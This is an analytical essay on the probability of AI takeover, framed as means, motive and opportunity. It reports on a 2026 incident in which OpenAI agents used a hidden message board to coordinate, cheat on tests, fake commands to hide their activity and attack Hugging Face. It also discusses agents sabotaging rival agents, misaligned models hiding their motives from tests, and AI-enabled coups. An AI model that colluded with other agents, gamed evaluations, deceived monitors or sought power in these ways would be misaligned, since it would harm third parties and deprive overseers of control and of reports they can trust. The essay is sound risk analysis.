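The highest figure is 32 times the lowest, although all nine use the same three overall estimates. Measuring those three more precisely would not reduce the spread. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove a related result about a standard way of estimating the reliability of linked AI agents, which fits a model of how the agents' failures depend on each other. If the model is wrong, collecting more data narrows the margin of error around the wrong answer, and the user cannot tell this from the output.

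Measuring how often things happen together is more useful. In a study of a four-stage chain, Bhardwaj and colleagues narrowed the range of possible answers by 85.7% when they replaced ten measurements of the stages' performance, including their joint performance, with fourteen. For AI takeover, the equivalent would be to study motive in the systems closest to having the means, then find out how much access people give to systems that seem to have both means and motive.

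Researchers rarely calculate the probability that all three hold. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds that current tests treat each relevant property of AI systems largely in isolation, and that assuming independence could make the risk look too high or too low. It notes that a system may need situational awareness, which includes recognizing when people are testing it, before it can reliably hide its abilities in tests. If so, nearly every system that can reliably hide its abilities also has situational awareness. The probability that a system has both properties is then close to the probability that it can hide its abilities, and multiplying their separate probabilities would count situational awareness twice.

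Multiplying separate test results does not solve this. The loss-of-control score of Huang and colleagues, for example, multiplies three test scores. The result can help to compare models, but it isn't the probability that a model will escape control.

By the chain rule, a sceptic who accepts a 50% probability of means but puts the joint probability below 1% must believe that the other two factors multiply to less than 2%. For example, if they put the chance of motive given means at 10%, they must put the chance of opportunity given means and motive below 20%.

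## Which agent or team must meet all three conditions

Means, motive and opportunity can all exist among AI systems without any one system having all three. For example, a company's newest model might have the abilities a takeover would require but reliably do what its users intend. An experimental model at a university might be disposed to seize power but barely able to write a working program. A third system might run part of a power grid but have neither unusual skill nor any disposition to misuse its position.

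Multiplying probabilities doesn't prevent this mistake. In the example, the probability that some AI has the means is 100%, as are the probabilities for motive and opportunity, so the product is 100%. But the probability that one system meets all three conditions is 0%. People who follow AI through the news can easily make this mistake, because the most capable model, the worst-behaved model and the model with the widest access all get headlines and may be three different models.

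The three systems could still be dangerous together. If the university model persuaded the other two to help it, the team would have what no member has alone. This is *pooling*: the members use their abilities and access for one end. By the chain rule:

P(a team meets all three conditions) = P(its members have all three between them) × P(they pool them, given that they have them)

To pool what they have, the members must be able to communicate. They need a shared aim, or a bargain that gives each of them something, and each must be able to trust the others to do their part. They must also hide the plan from anyone who could stop it, at least until it is too late.

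Researchers already focus on groups. METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced AI, studies "rogue deployments". Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. Carlsmith notes that the most powerful human actors have always been groups equipped with technology, such as countries and companies, and that AI systems can form groups too.

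### One copy

A lone copy doesn't need to find or trust partners, so an estimate of its chance of taking over doesn't need the extra factor for pooling. But a copy usually runs for a limited time on limited computing power, which makes it a weak candidate for a takeover.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to cheat on a test, shows how much this limit matters. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, think the agents together reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. About ten hours after one agent started the board, a second agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget found it and asked for the first agent's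 notes. The first agent sent them, and the second went on to direct much of the work.

That handover also weakens the requirement that one agent meet all the conditions at the same time. One copy can find an opening and a later copy can use it, if the information survives until then.

A lone copy might also start more copies of itself, if it had access to enough computing power. It would then need only the means and opportunity to make those copies, which is much easier than taking over the world. It could write the new copies' instructions, so they would be less likely to work against each other.

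### Many copies of one model

Copies of a model share its weights, so if one has the skills, they all do. Their opportunities differ because people deploy them in different places. A shared motive greatly raises or lowers the risk, depending on how many copies a takeover attempt needs.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of a model that is skilled enough for a takeover. Each copy independently has a 0.1% chance of having an opportunity, so on average ten copies have one. Each copy also has a 1% chance of having a motive, whether or not it has an opportunity.

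If the motive comes entirely from the weights, either every copy has it or none does. There is a 1% chance that they all do, and in that case at least one almost certainly has an opportunity. The probability that at least one copy has both motive and opportunity is therefore about 1%.

If the motive varies independently from copy to copy, each copy has a 0.01 × 0.001 chance of having both, or one in 100,000. The probability that at least one of the 10,000 does is:

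1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

This is about 9.5%, more than nine times as high. The average number of copies with both is 0.1 in either case. When the copies share a motive, usually none of them have both, but one time in a hundred about ten do. Occasionally one copy has both when the motives are independent, and hardly ever more than one.

Now suppose that an attempt needs five such copies. If the copies share a motive, the probability is still about 1%, because when they all have the motive, there is a 97% chance that at least five have an opportunity. If their motives are independent, the probability falls to about one in 13 million. Sharing a motive therefore makes a lone attempt less likely and a joint one more likely. This is true even of a joint attempt that needs only two copies, which has a probability of about 1% with a shared motive and 0.5% with independent ones.

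Copies can also share an opportunity, since a single flaw in the developer's safeguards might give one to every copy at once. Throughout the table, each copy has a 1% chance of having a motive and a 0.1% chance of having an opportunity, and the only thing that changes is whether the copies share them.

| Motive | Opportunity | At least one copy has both | At least five copies have both |
|---|---|---|---|
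| Shared | Independent | 1% | 1% |
| Independent | Independent | 9.5% | 0.000008% |
| Shared | Shared | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Independent | Shared | 0.1% | 0.1% |

For an attempt that needs several copies of an AI, the worst combination is a shared motive with independent opportunities. Companies use AI in roughly this way, running one set of weights in thousands of different offices.

The motives of real copies probably fall between the two extremes. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that the weights give every copy a motive, and that otherwise each copy has about a 0.5% chance of acquiring one from its own circumstances. There is then a 5.4% chance that at least one copy has both motive and opportunity, and a 0.5% chance that at least five do. Nearly all the risk of a joint attempt comes from the weights, even though they account for only half of each copy's chance of having a motive.

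These figures don't account for copies recruiting each other. When motives and opportunities are both independent, about 100 copies have a motive and about ten have an opportunity, but there is a 90% chance that no copy has both. This is reassuring only if the copies with a motive can't get help from those with an opportunity. If they can, the copies almost certainly have everything they need between them, and the risk depends on whether they cooperate.

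Identical weights don't guarantee that copies will cooperate. If each copy's goal is to finish its own task, two copies with incompatible tasks are rivals. Anthropic tested this by having Claude agents work on the same code with conflicting instructions, such as converting it to different programming languages. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that the agents tried to shut one another down, and some resorted to increasingly aggressive self-replicating malware. A developer can't rely on this rivalry for safety, since most customers want their agents to work together.

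Anderson also points out that copies can come to share a motive after deployment. One copy may pass an idea to another, or something in a shared work environment, such as a codebase that thousands of copies read, may trigger the same motive in all of them. Copies can therefore share a motive even if it appears only in some contexts.

### The OpenAI agents of 2026

Until 2026, whether separate AI agents would pool their efforts without permission was a mostly theoretical question. In May of that year, OpenAI agents in separate test environments began leaving messages for one another. According to the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, this seems to have started when researchers failed to give a model a file it needed and the model tried to ask other models for it. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems. While patching the system, OpenAI wiped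 the agents' message board, apparently without noticing it was there. Within days, other agents had set up a new one.

Wijk and colleagues studied this board. OpenAI had meant to isolate the roughly 1,200 agents on it from one another, but they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

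OpenAI had not given the agents a joint assignment, but those with impossible tasks shared the problem of how to get a passing score anyway. They divided the work, and some took charge. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agent with the large budget sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents they picked at random had received work that could be traced to it.

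Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, over 90% joined in. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task. An agent may have treated another agent's request much like a user's instruction, so it could have helped without sharing that agent's aim at the start.

Some agents even volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their chances of passing, because the results would help others. Many of these volunteers had little budget left or believed they had already disqualified themselves, so they had little to lose, and their volunteering is weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems. At least one agent with a very large remaining budget also agreed, after others pressed it to.

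Trust was a bigger problem. Anyone on the board could post under any name, and one agent accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who wrote them, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A system of holds and vetoes often stopped agents from interfering with one another's work, but one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan and went ahead when nobody replied.

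The agents also stayed hidden from people, though this barely tested their secrecy. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face, but Anderson notes that the company had deliberately switched off its monitoring systems for these tests. The agents worked hard to hide their cheating from an automated scorer but rarely reasoned about hiding it from humans.

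Wijk and colleagues found that none of the agents whose records they examined reported the attack to a person, and only a handful considered doing so. One agent decided that the activity was malicious and didn't take part, but its refusal had no effect on the others. A team can keep working even if many members refuse to help, as long as those members stay silent.

The team was also fragile. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, and activity fell sharply. An outside process probably shut them down. Agents that depend on their developer's computers can lose their whole organisation this way unless they have first obtained computers of their own.

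A second discovery makes it less likely that the incident was a single accident. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports about 18,000 posts on the public internet by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents shared answers and ways around their restrictions during a task that involved looking things up online. The researchers who found the posts believe these agents were a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face.

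Together, the incidents are good evidence that copies can find a channel, divide up work and recruit one another without human help, but much weaker evidence of a motive for takeover. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. The classifiers labelled 97 as wanting access to the test's scorer or information about it, and only 21 as wanting to help other agents. The agents in the attack believed the scorer would read their records for signs of cheating, but OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that did this. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

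In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues against reading malice into the agents' messages. He says that a model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how it produced its output, and that a model that has read many stories about rebellious AI may imitate them. He also notes that the model had reportedly been tuned to cooperate, which makes the communication less surprising. These are good reasons to doubt that the agents were plotting against humanity, but they cast less doubt on the pooling, because the evidence for it is what the agents did. If ordinary training for teamwork produced the pooling, more of it is likely, since companies want agents that work well in teams.

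Cotra, one of the three investigators, reaches a more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She judges that the agents went more than half the way from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a complete takeover. In her scenario, a later group of agents keeps a hidden operation running inside an AI company. It draws in newer, more capable models, tampers with the systems meant to detect it, and gradually gains control of how the company develops AI. By then, governments and armies may depend on the company's AI systems. She expects the most advanced agents to be capable of the first step within about six months of August 2026.

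Cotra's 50% measures progress toward a takeover, not its probability, and most of the motive is still missing. A group of agents that wants to pass a test has little reason to keep running after the test ends. Cotra assumes another jump in the ambition of agents' goals as large as the last one, along with similar jumps in their cooperation and deceptiveness. That could happen, but the incident doesn't show how likely it is.

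Anderson suggests that groups might have more ambitious aims than typical agents, because agents with ambitious goals are more likely to need help and recruit others. If so, testing agents one at a time would underestimate the ambition of the groups they form. He calls the evidence from the Hugging Face incident mixed, because the agents mostly looked for partners after getting stuck, which fits his argument, but the group kept to its modest aim throughout.

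The obvious defence is to isolate agents from one another. OpenAI had tried this, but Cotra told reporters that relying only on secure test environments is a "losing battle" because the agents will be much more capable in six months (Axios, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). Her argument assumes that the agents will still be motivated to look for holes in these environments. Developers could also train agents to report unauthorised cooperation, so that any agent trying to recruit others would risk being reported.

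### Different AI systems

About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one OpenAI research model, and the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models worked together readily, but they came from the same company and had the same kind of task, so their cooperation is only weak evidence that AI systems with conflicting goals would unite.

Such systems would need to strike a bargain. Suppose one system's goal is to have as much computing power as possible and another's is to preserve a particular set of laws forever. They could agree to take control from humans and divide the gains, but each would have to expect the other to keep its promise afterwards, when no court could enforce it. The stronger system might do better by betraying the weaker one, which might foresee this and refuse the deal.

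Sceptics argue that AIs with different goals have no strong reason to unite against humans in particular. People's values differ too, yet most people get what they want through work, trade and law, because conflict is destructive and might fail. An AI could reason the same way. It would have no reason to prefer another system to a human as a partner just because that system is also an AI. Humans might even be the better allies, since they already control the courts, the money and the computers, and could reward a system for exposing a plot.

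This argument is persuasive when AI systems are about as strong as the humans they deal with and have something to gain from the existing order. It is less persuasive if they become so powerful that humans have little to offer them. AI systems might also find it easier to trust one another than to trust people, for example if they could inspect each other's code. And systems trained in similar ways, or with one another's help, may have fewer differences to bargain over than one would expect of separate systems.

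Carlsmith's argument for taking the risk seriously doesn't require AI systems to form an alliance. He counts their power-seeking "in aggregate" when he asks whether it will disempower humanity, and he gives less weight than some earlier writers to scenarios in which one actor dominates the world. Many systems could each take some of the power humans now have, without a common plan and without any one of them dominating.

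For example, one system might gain control of a large cloud-computing company, another of a small country's government and a third of a network of automated factories. None would have the means to take over the world alone, and they might never communicate. But if enough systems did this and people could not reverse it, humans would have lost control of their future. This would count as an AI takeover, because the definition allows for more than one system.

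The conjunction argument still applies to each of these systems, but the threshold is lower. Each needs the means, motive and opportunity to take and keep its own share, and no system or team needs them for the whole. A forecaster who considered only systems capable of world domination would miss this route.

Unlike coordinated systems, systems that act separately will probably not act at the same moment, so the first seizures would warn people and give them time to respond to the rest. The systems would also get in one another's way, since two of them can't both control the same factory. This kind of takeover is most plausible if the seizures come close together or if people don't act on the early ones.

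### People with AI systems

A team can also include humans, in which case no AI needs a motive of its own. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for a cyber-espionage campaign. According to Anderson, the group used Claude to split the work into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents. The hackers had the motive, and each agent saw too little of the work to have a reason to refuse.

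The same division of labour could work on the scale of a government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, considers how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state. The people supply the motive, and the means come from AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. The opportunity comes largely from the plotters' positions, since the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies.

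Even dictators have always needed soldiers, civil servants and workers to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse, resign, strike or talk to a journalist. Suppose a coup needs the help of 20 officers, and each independently has an 80% chance of going along with it. The chance that all 20 do is 0.8^20, or about 1%. If the plotter can replace 15 of them with AI systems that always obey him, he needs only five officers, and the chance rises to 33%. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but replacing an officer still leaves one fewer person who might refuse.

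Forethought describes three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

- *Singular loyalty.* An institution replaces its staff with AI systems that obey its leader above all. In an army under pressure to keep up with a rival, for example, a head of state might insist that military robots follow his orders, and nobody might settle what they should do if an order is illegal.
- *Secret loyalty.* AI systems appear to serve the public but covertly serve one person. The head of an AI company could have obedient systems build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later ones, until armies were using them.
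- *Exclusive access.* A few people keep the most capable systems to themselves. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies, if each were as efficient as a human brain. A single person might have all of them working on a plan to seize power.

A coup of this kind overcomes most of the obstacles to pooling. The leader gives the orders, so the AI systems don't need to bargain, and the plan needs fewer human accomplices who could reveal it. The leader still has to trust the systems to obey, and safeguards can make that obedience less certain. Developers can train AI to refuse illegal orders, and outside auditors can look for secret loyalties. Forethought also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. A powerful leader might remove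 some of these safeguards first, although Forethought argues that nobody could remove all of them alone.

If the AI systems remain obedient, the result is a human takeover rather than an AI takeover. But the plotters might be wrong about the systems' loyalty. Forethought considers a coup that uses misaligned systems that only pretend to be loyal. The coup might succeed for a time, until the systems seized power from the people who had armed them. By acting on their own motive, the plotters would have given the systems an opportunity that the systems could not have created themselves.

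In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published by Forethought, Torges (2026) estimates a probability of about 23% that a group of fewer than 25 people will control humanity's future. Such a group could choose humanity's long-run direction, and nobody could remove them. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century, and that AI systems by then reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

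Most of the 23% involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, which Torges puts at 2–10%, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. In the other, the head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only an AI company's leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a government could see the danger and has the power to stop such a leader.

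Torges added up the midpoints of his ranges for each route. Adding is reasonable because the routes are alternatives, and only one group can end up in control. The inputs are much less certain. They combine his own judgement with a simple model that also relies on judgement, and almost all of them assume that a country has about a 70% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. If that chance were 35%, most of his estimates would roughly halve.

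Torges's 23% applies only to futures that meet his two assumptions. If those futures had a combined probability of 50%, for example, they would add 11.5 percentage points to the overall probability that a small group takes control. The 23% is also not part of the probability of an AI takeover, because it assumes that the AI systems are obedient. Showing that AI systems will never have a motive of their own would bring the estimate for AI takeover close to zero but would not change Torges's estimate.

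## How each condition changes the chance of the others

Means, motive and opportunity may occur together because of a common cause, such as hasty development, but they also affect one another directly. Greater ability can make a takeover more attractive to an AI system, earn it wider access and help it hide its aims. However, people tend to correct or restrict a system that visibly misbehaves, which makes a takeover less likely.

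### Better odds can create a motive

Carlsmith uses "go rogue" to mean that an AI system seeks power in harmful ways that its developers didn't intend. He divides the conditions for this into three groups: agency, motivation and incentives.

The agency conditions concern how the system makes decisions. It must be able to search for plans, choose between them and carry them out, and this planning must drive what it does. A language model might be able to plan even though its output doesn't come from a plan. The system must also stick to a plan long enough to complete it. Its search must include plans for going rogue, so it has to understand the world well enough to see how it could gain and use power.

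There are two motivation conditions. First, the system must care, at least in part, about outcomes in the world, because power is mainly useful for affecting them. Second, it must care about outcomes far enough ahead that it has time to gain power and use it. An agent with five minutes to get coffee doesn't have that time.

A system that meets all these conditions may still have no good reason to go rogue. Carlsmith compares its best rogue option with its best alternative. The comparison depends on how likely the rogue option is to succeed and on four attitudes:

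- *Non-rogue satisfaction* is how good the best alternative is from the system's point of view.
- *Ambition* is how much the system values the power it would gain.
- *Inhibition* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying.
- *Failure aversion* is how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt.

His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have to live abroad under a false identity. Her decision depends on how much she likes her job, wants the money on those terms, minds lying and stealing, and fears getting caught.

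Carlsmith gives no formula, but a simple version would be that she steals if

p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

where p is the probability of success, A her ambition, I her inhibition, F her failure aversion and S her satisfaction with her job. Say that A is 100, I is 20, F is 60 and S is 30. At a 50% chance of success the theft is worth 10 to her, so she stays honest. At 80% it is worth 52, and she steals. Her values are the same in both cases, and she changes her mind at about 64%.

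Whether an AI system has a motive for takeover can therefore depend on its chance of success, and a system without a motive may gain one if it becomes more capable or the safeguards against it weaken. But better odds don't give every agent a motive. If the employee valued her job at 90, she would turn down a theft worth 80 even if it were certain to succeed.

Carlsmith expects AI systems to meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, by default. Companies want systems that can run experiments, manage week-long projects and help a business grow over five years, which requires planning towards real outcomes. He is less sure how far ahead these systems will plan, since he sees no strong commercial reason to build AI that cares about the indefinite future. He considers the argument for the incentive condition much weaker, even for superintelligent systems.

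In his view, the classic argument for AI risk gets around this difficulty by assuming an extremely powerful AI that could take over the world easily and in many ways. Its chance of success would be close to 100%, so its fear of failure would hardly matter. Its inhibitions would matter less too, because if it was unwilling to kill or lie, it could probably find a way to take power without doing either. It would then only have to prefer ruling the world to its best alternative, and even slight ambition could be enough for that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined an AI with the modest task of making some paperclips, which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has made them.

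This reasoning depends on the assumption that takeover is easy. If a system has a 60% chance of success and its only route requires deceiving its users, it has to weigh all four attitudes. Its developers can influence each attitude, as well as the odds of success. Carlsmith points out that societies prevent crime in a similar way, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong, and neither method has to be perfect.

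The classic argument relies on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that power is useful for so many goals that a wide range of agents would seek it. Critics have attacked this claim. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the leading defences of it and concludes that none supports a version strong enough for the argument about existential risk. One critic of Carlsmith's earlier work noted that more power would also help toddlers and toads reach their goals, which is no reason to think they are disposed to disempower humanity.

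The objection is a good one against inferring a motive from the usefulness of power alone. It has less force against the claim that better odds of success make a motive more likely. If a system could take over with almost no risk or effort, a weak form of instrumental convergence is enough to give it a motive. The more risk or effort a takeover would involve, the stronger the form has to be.

### Trade or conflict

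Sceptics argue that work, trade and law usually serve people better than conflict, and this also applies to a single AI system. Some critics think a takeover could be easy and still not be worth the trouble, because even an easy conquest has some downside, and a more capable system can also gain more by lawful means, so it has less reason to attempt one. They add that if different values were enough to make violence rational, history would contain far more attempts to seize power than it does.

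This argument works for systems that expect to do very well under human rules or that don't want very much. Suppose a system cares only about its share of the world's resources and values every additional share equally. If a takeover attempt has a 90% chance of success but would destroy 40% of the resources, it is worth 54% of them on average (0.9 × 0.6). The system would attempt it if trade could earn it only 10%, but not if trade could earn it 60%. A system with more modest wants might settle for the 10%, if that was enough to get nearly everything it wanted.

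History is less reassuring than it seems, because no person has ever had an easy way to take over the world. Carlsmith has replied to critics that few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. The effort and the poor odds deter people from trying to build the company.

Another reply is that if an AI's values hardly overlap with human ones, a future under human rules may be worth almost nothing to it. It might then look for plans that appear harmless but shift the balance of power in its favour. Trade would suit this aim, since a system can trade peacefully for years and stop when it no longer needs to. And a system that could lawfully earn 60% of the world's resources might leave people with little control over their future.

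The possibility of trade is still a reason to expect restraint from AI systems that would face a hard fight, because a system that could trade would need better odds of success before it had a motive to rebel. Its motive would still depend on those odds. The possibility of trade also gives developers a reason to make honest cooperation worth more to their systems than rebellion.

### Capable systems get more access

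Companies give more work to AI systems that do it well, and the work often comes with passwords, budgets and computers. Governments may do the same. In Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations*, Cotra argues that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. They will need it to find and repair software flaws, detect fraud and filter propaganda. She thinks every country's military would eventually depend wholly on AI for defence against other countries' AI-run militaries. If the American and Chinese systems were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even with different goals.

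This dependence is the last step in the scenario Cotra drew from the Hugging Face attack. It would let the rogue agents gain "hard power", the ability to use force, without breaking into any army's systems.

Developers might also hand over control to AI systems on purpose. Mowshowitz (2026, *Being Against Handoverism*) thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that this is deeply unwanted but have no better solution. The only sound alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

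However, Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that people give AI systems access when the systems are reliable, not merely capable. Waymo spent more than a decade on its driverless taxis before it opened a fully driverless service to the public, and it began in small areas with new roads and sunny weather. By June 2026 its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. The reliability of agents built on language models lags far behind their abilities, and Skorburg thinks this gap protects people from a takeover for now, though he doesn't expect it to last.

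It is much more doubtful whether wider access would be enough to seize power by force. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) draws on his experience as a military company commander. He sees three ways AI could overcome armed forces: taking control of their weapons, building its own, or persuading or threatening their leaders into standing down.

Steckler answers the first by describing how much an AI would have to control. The United States has more than two million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of aircraft and tanks, and hundreds of warships. People operate nearly all this equipment, guard it and keep it offline. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Today's "AI-enabled"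 drones still need someone to switch them on, or a crew to launch them from a catapult.

Steckler also doesn't expect the military to replace this equipment quickly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the command system for American nuclear weapons used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. He accepts that a superintelligence might overcome any one obstacle, but thinks it very unlikely to overcome them all.

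Kaveh (2026) makes a similar case about factories and supply chains in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*. Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, complains that stories of extinction devote tens of thousands of words to computer science and two or three vague paragraphs to how everyone dies. His main target is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. In one of its endings, quoted in Pinker’s *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), an AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030.

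Kaveh replies that moving enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without being caught. Greater intelligence is always enough to win at chess, but even a very clever engineer has to wait for materials. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) adds that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029, and a world that can do that should also be able to defend itself much better.

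Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nothing slows development (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He argues that a system could have such abilities even if it were trained entirely inside a data centre. His estimate covers the means, but not whether the system would want to overthrow anyone.

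Steckler and Kaveh are persuasive about the next few years, especially against the idea that hackers in a data centre could disarm an army. Their case weakens over longer periods, because most of the obstacles they describe can be overcome with time. A system with the skill to get past one obstacle is also more likely to get past the others. And Steckler's three routes are alternatives, so a system that talked a president into standing down would not need to fly a helicopter.

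Most of Steckler and Kaveh's points are also reasons to lower the probability of means, rather than to doubt the link between means and opportunity. A system that could overcome armies and supply chains would be so useful that people would probably have already given it a great deal of access. In Cotra's scenario, opportunity can also lead to means. Agents that control a company's computers and its next generation of models have gained resources as well as opportunity, so a chance to take a little power can give them the means to take much more.

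### A capable system can hide its motive

In the *AI 2027* ending, the AI waits until people believe they have solved alignment, and it cures most diseases and ends poverty before it turns on anyone. Carlsmith's framework explains why a misaligned system might wait. If a takeover attempt would probably fail now, the system does better by behaving well, which also earns it the trust and access that would make a later attempt more likely to succeed. People therefore can't easily tell whether a capable system that behaves well has good aims or is waiting for a better opportunity.

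Suppose 20 of every 100 models have a motive for takeover, and developers scrap any model that shows it in a test. If the models are weak and the test exposes 90% of those with a motive, developers scrap 18, and two of the remaining 82 (2.4%) have a motive. If the models are more capable and the test exposes only 30%, developers scrap six, and 14 of the remaining 94 (15%) have a motive.

Passing the test still lowers the chance that a model is misaligned, from 20% to 15%. But the test could not expose any of the misaligned models that remain, so another test of the same kind may add little.

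Retraining the models that fail the test can be worse than scrapping them. If retraining removes the motive from three of the six but only teaches the other three to pass the test, 17 of the 100 models will have a hidden motive, and none will show any sign of misalignment that the developers know how to look for.

Concealment leads developers to underestimate how common a motive is among capable systems, but it doesn't make the motive more common. It also raises the probability that a system with both means and motive gets an opportunity, because nobody sees a reason to withhold one.

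There is now fairly strong evidence that AI agents can conceal what they do. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra reports that about 7% of the records she and her colleagues studied contained fake commands, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another in the background. The fakes they found were fairly obvious and looked like small experiments, but more careful ones might have escaped notice. The fakes also affected records that the human investigators read.

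Cotra says the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or to pursue a long-term plan. Hiding a goal for years would be harder than faking a command, because the system would have to recognise every serious test and its goal would have to survive further training. Waiting would also be risky, since a developer may replace a model within months and the successor may not share its goals. Some misaligned systems might therefore act before they were likely to succeed, which would give people a warning.

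### Warnings, correction and closer supervision

Developers have commercial reasons to correct visible misalignment, since an agent that deletes its customers' databases is hard to sell. If the cause is difficult to remove, the developer can take away the agent's access instead. Either response makes it less likely that the same system has both motive and opportunity. A failure in a weak system may also lead people to guard stronger ones more closely.

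Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, sees this happening already. Gyges says there was one big incident in July 2026 and there have been none since, because companies now watch their AI. Humans also supply the electricity, hardware and maintenance that today's systems need, so they can switch off any system they are unhappy with. Gyges compares the remedy to the supervision of airlines, pharmacists, banks and power plants. According to Platformer, the investigators' 91-page report on the incident also prompted discussion of whether lawmakers should speed up work on ways to pace the development of the most advanced models.

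The same incident shows how slowly a warning can arrive. Agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, but the company didn't disclose the problem until the end of July, and the public learned how serious it was in August, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post for the first anniversary of the book of that name. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI seems to have discovered several days later that its own AI was responsible.

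Four months without another reported incident are therefore weaker evidence than Gyges suggests. Better supervision could plausibly explain them, but if agents had broken loose again in October, the public might not know yet. Cotra doubts that another warning this clear will come in time, because later groups of agents could hide their actions better and companies could play down what they find.

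Closer supervision of the most capable systems would help more than any other response, because those systems are the most likely to have the means. Developers have good reason to guard them, since an accident with a stronger model could do more harm. But developers use and test their strongest models internally before outsiders can examine them, and OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the tests in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Supervision that covers only the products a company sells would miss this internal use and testing.

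A warning lowers the risk only if people address its cause before much more capable systems arrive. If capabilities grow slowly, developers can use each generation's failures to improve training and safeguards for the next. With rapid growth, they may still be fixing one generation's faults when the next can already hide similar ones.

### Does great intelligence exclude a destructive goal?

A different objection is that a sufficiently intelligent system would see that taking over the world to make paperclips is wrong, or at least silly. If so, an AI intelligent enough to have the means would lack the motive. The standard reply is Bostrom's 2012 *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

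In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) answers a careful version of the objection, made by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. They argue that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Superintelligence means exceeding humans in virtually every kind of thinking, including ethical reasoning, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns only the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. They argue that a system with the first kind of intelligence could reflect on its goals and would discover that some are better than others.

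Häggström agrees that a superintelligent system could reflect on its goals. But it would need a standard to decide whether another goal is better, and the standard it has is its present goal. If its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, it would judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by the number of paperclips that would result. The switch would produce fewer, so it would keep its goal. If it switched because protecting ecosystems is nobler, its real goal was never simply to make paperclips.

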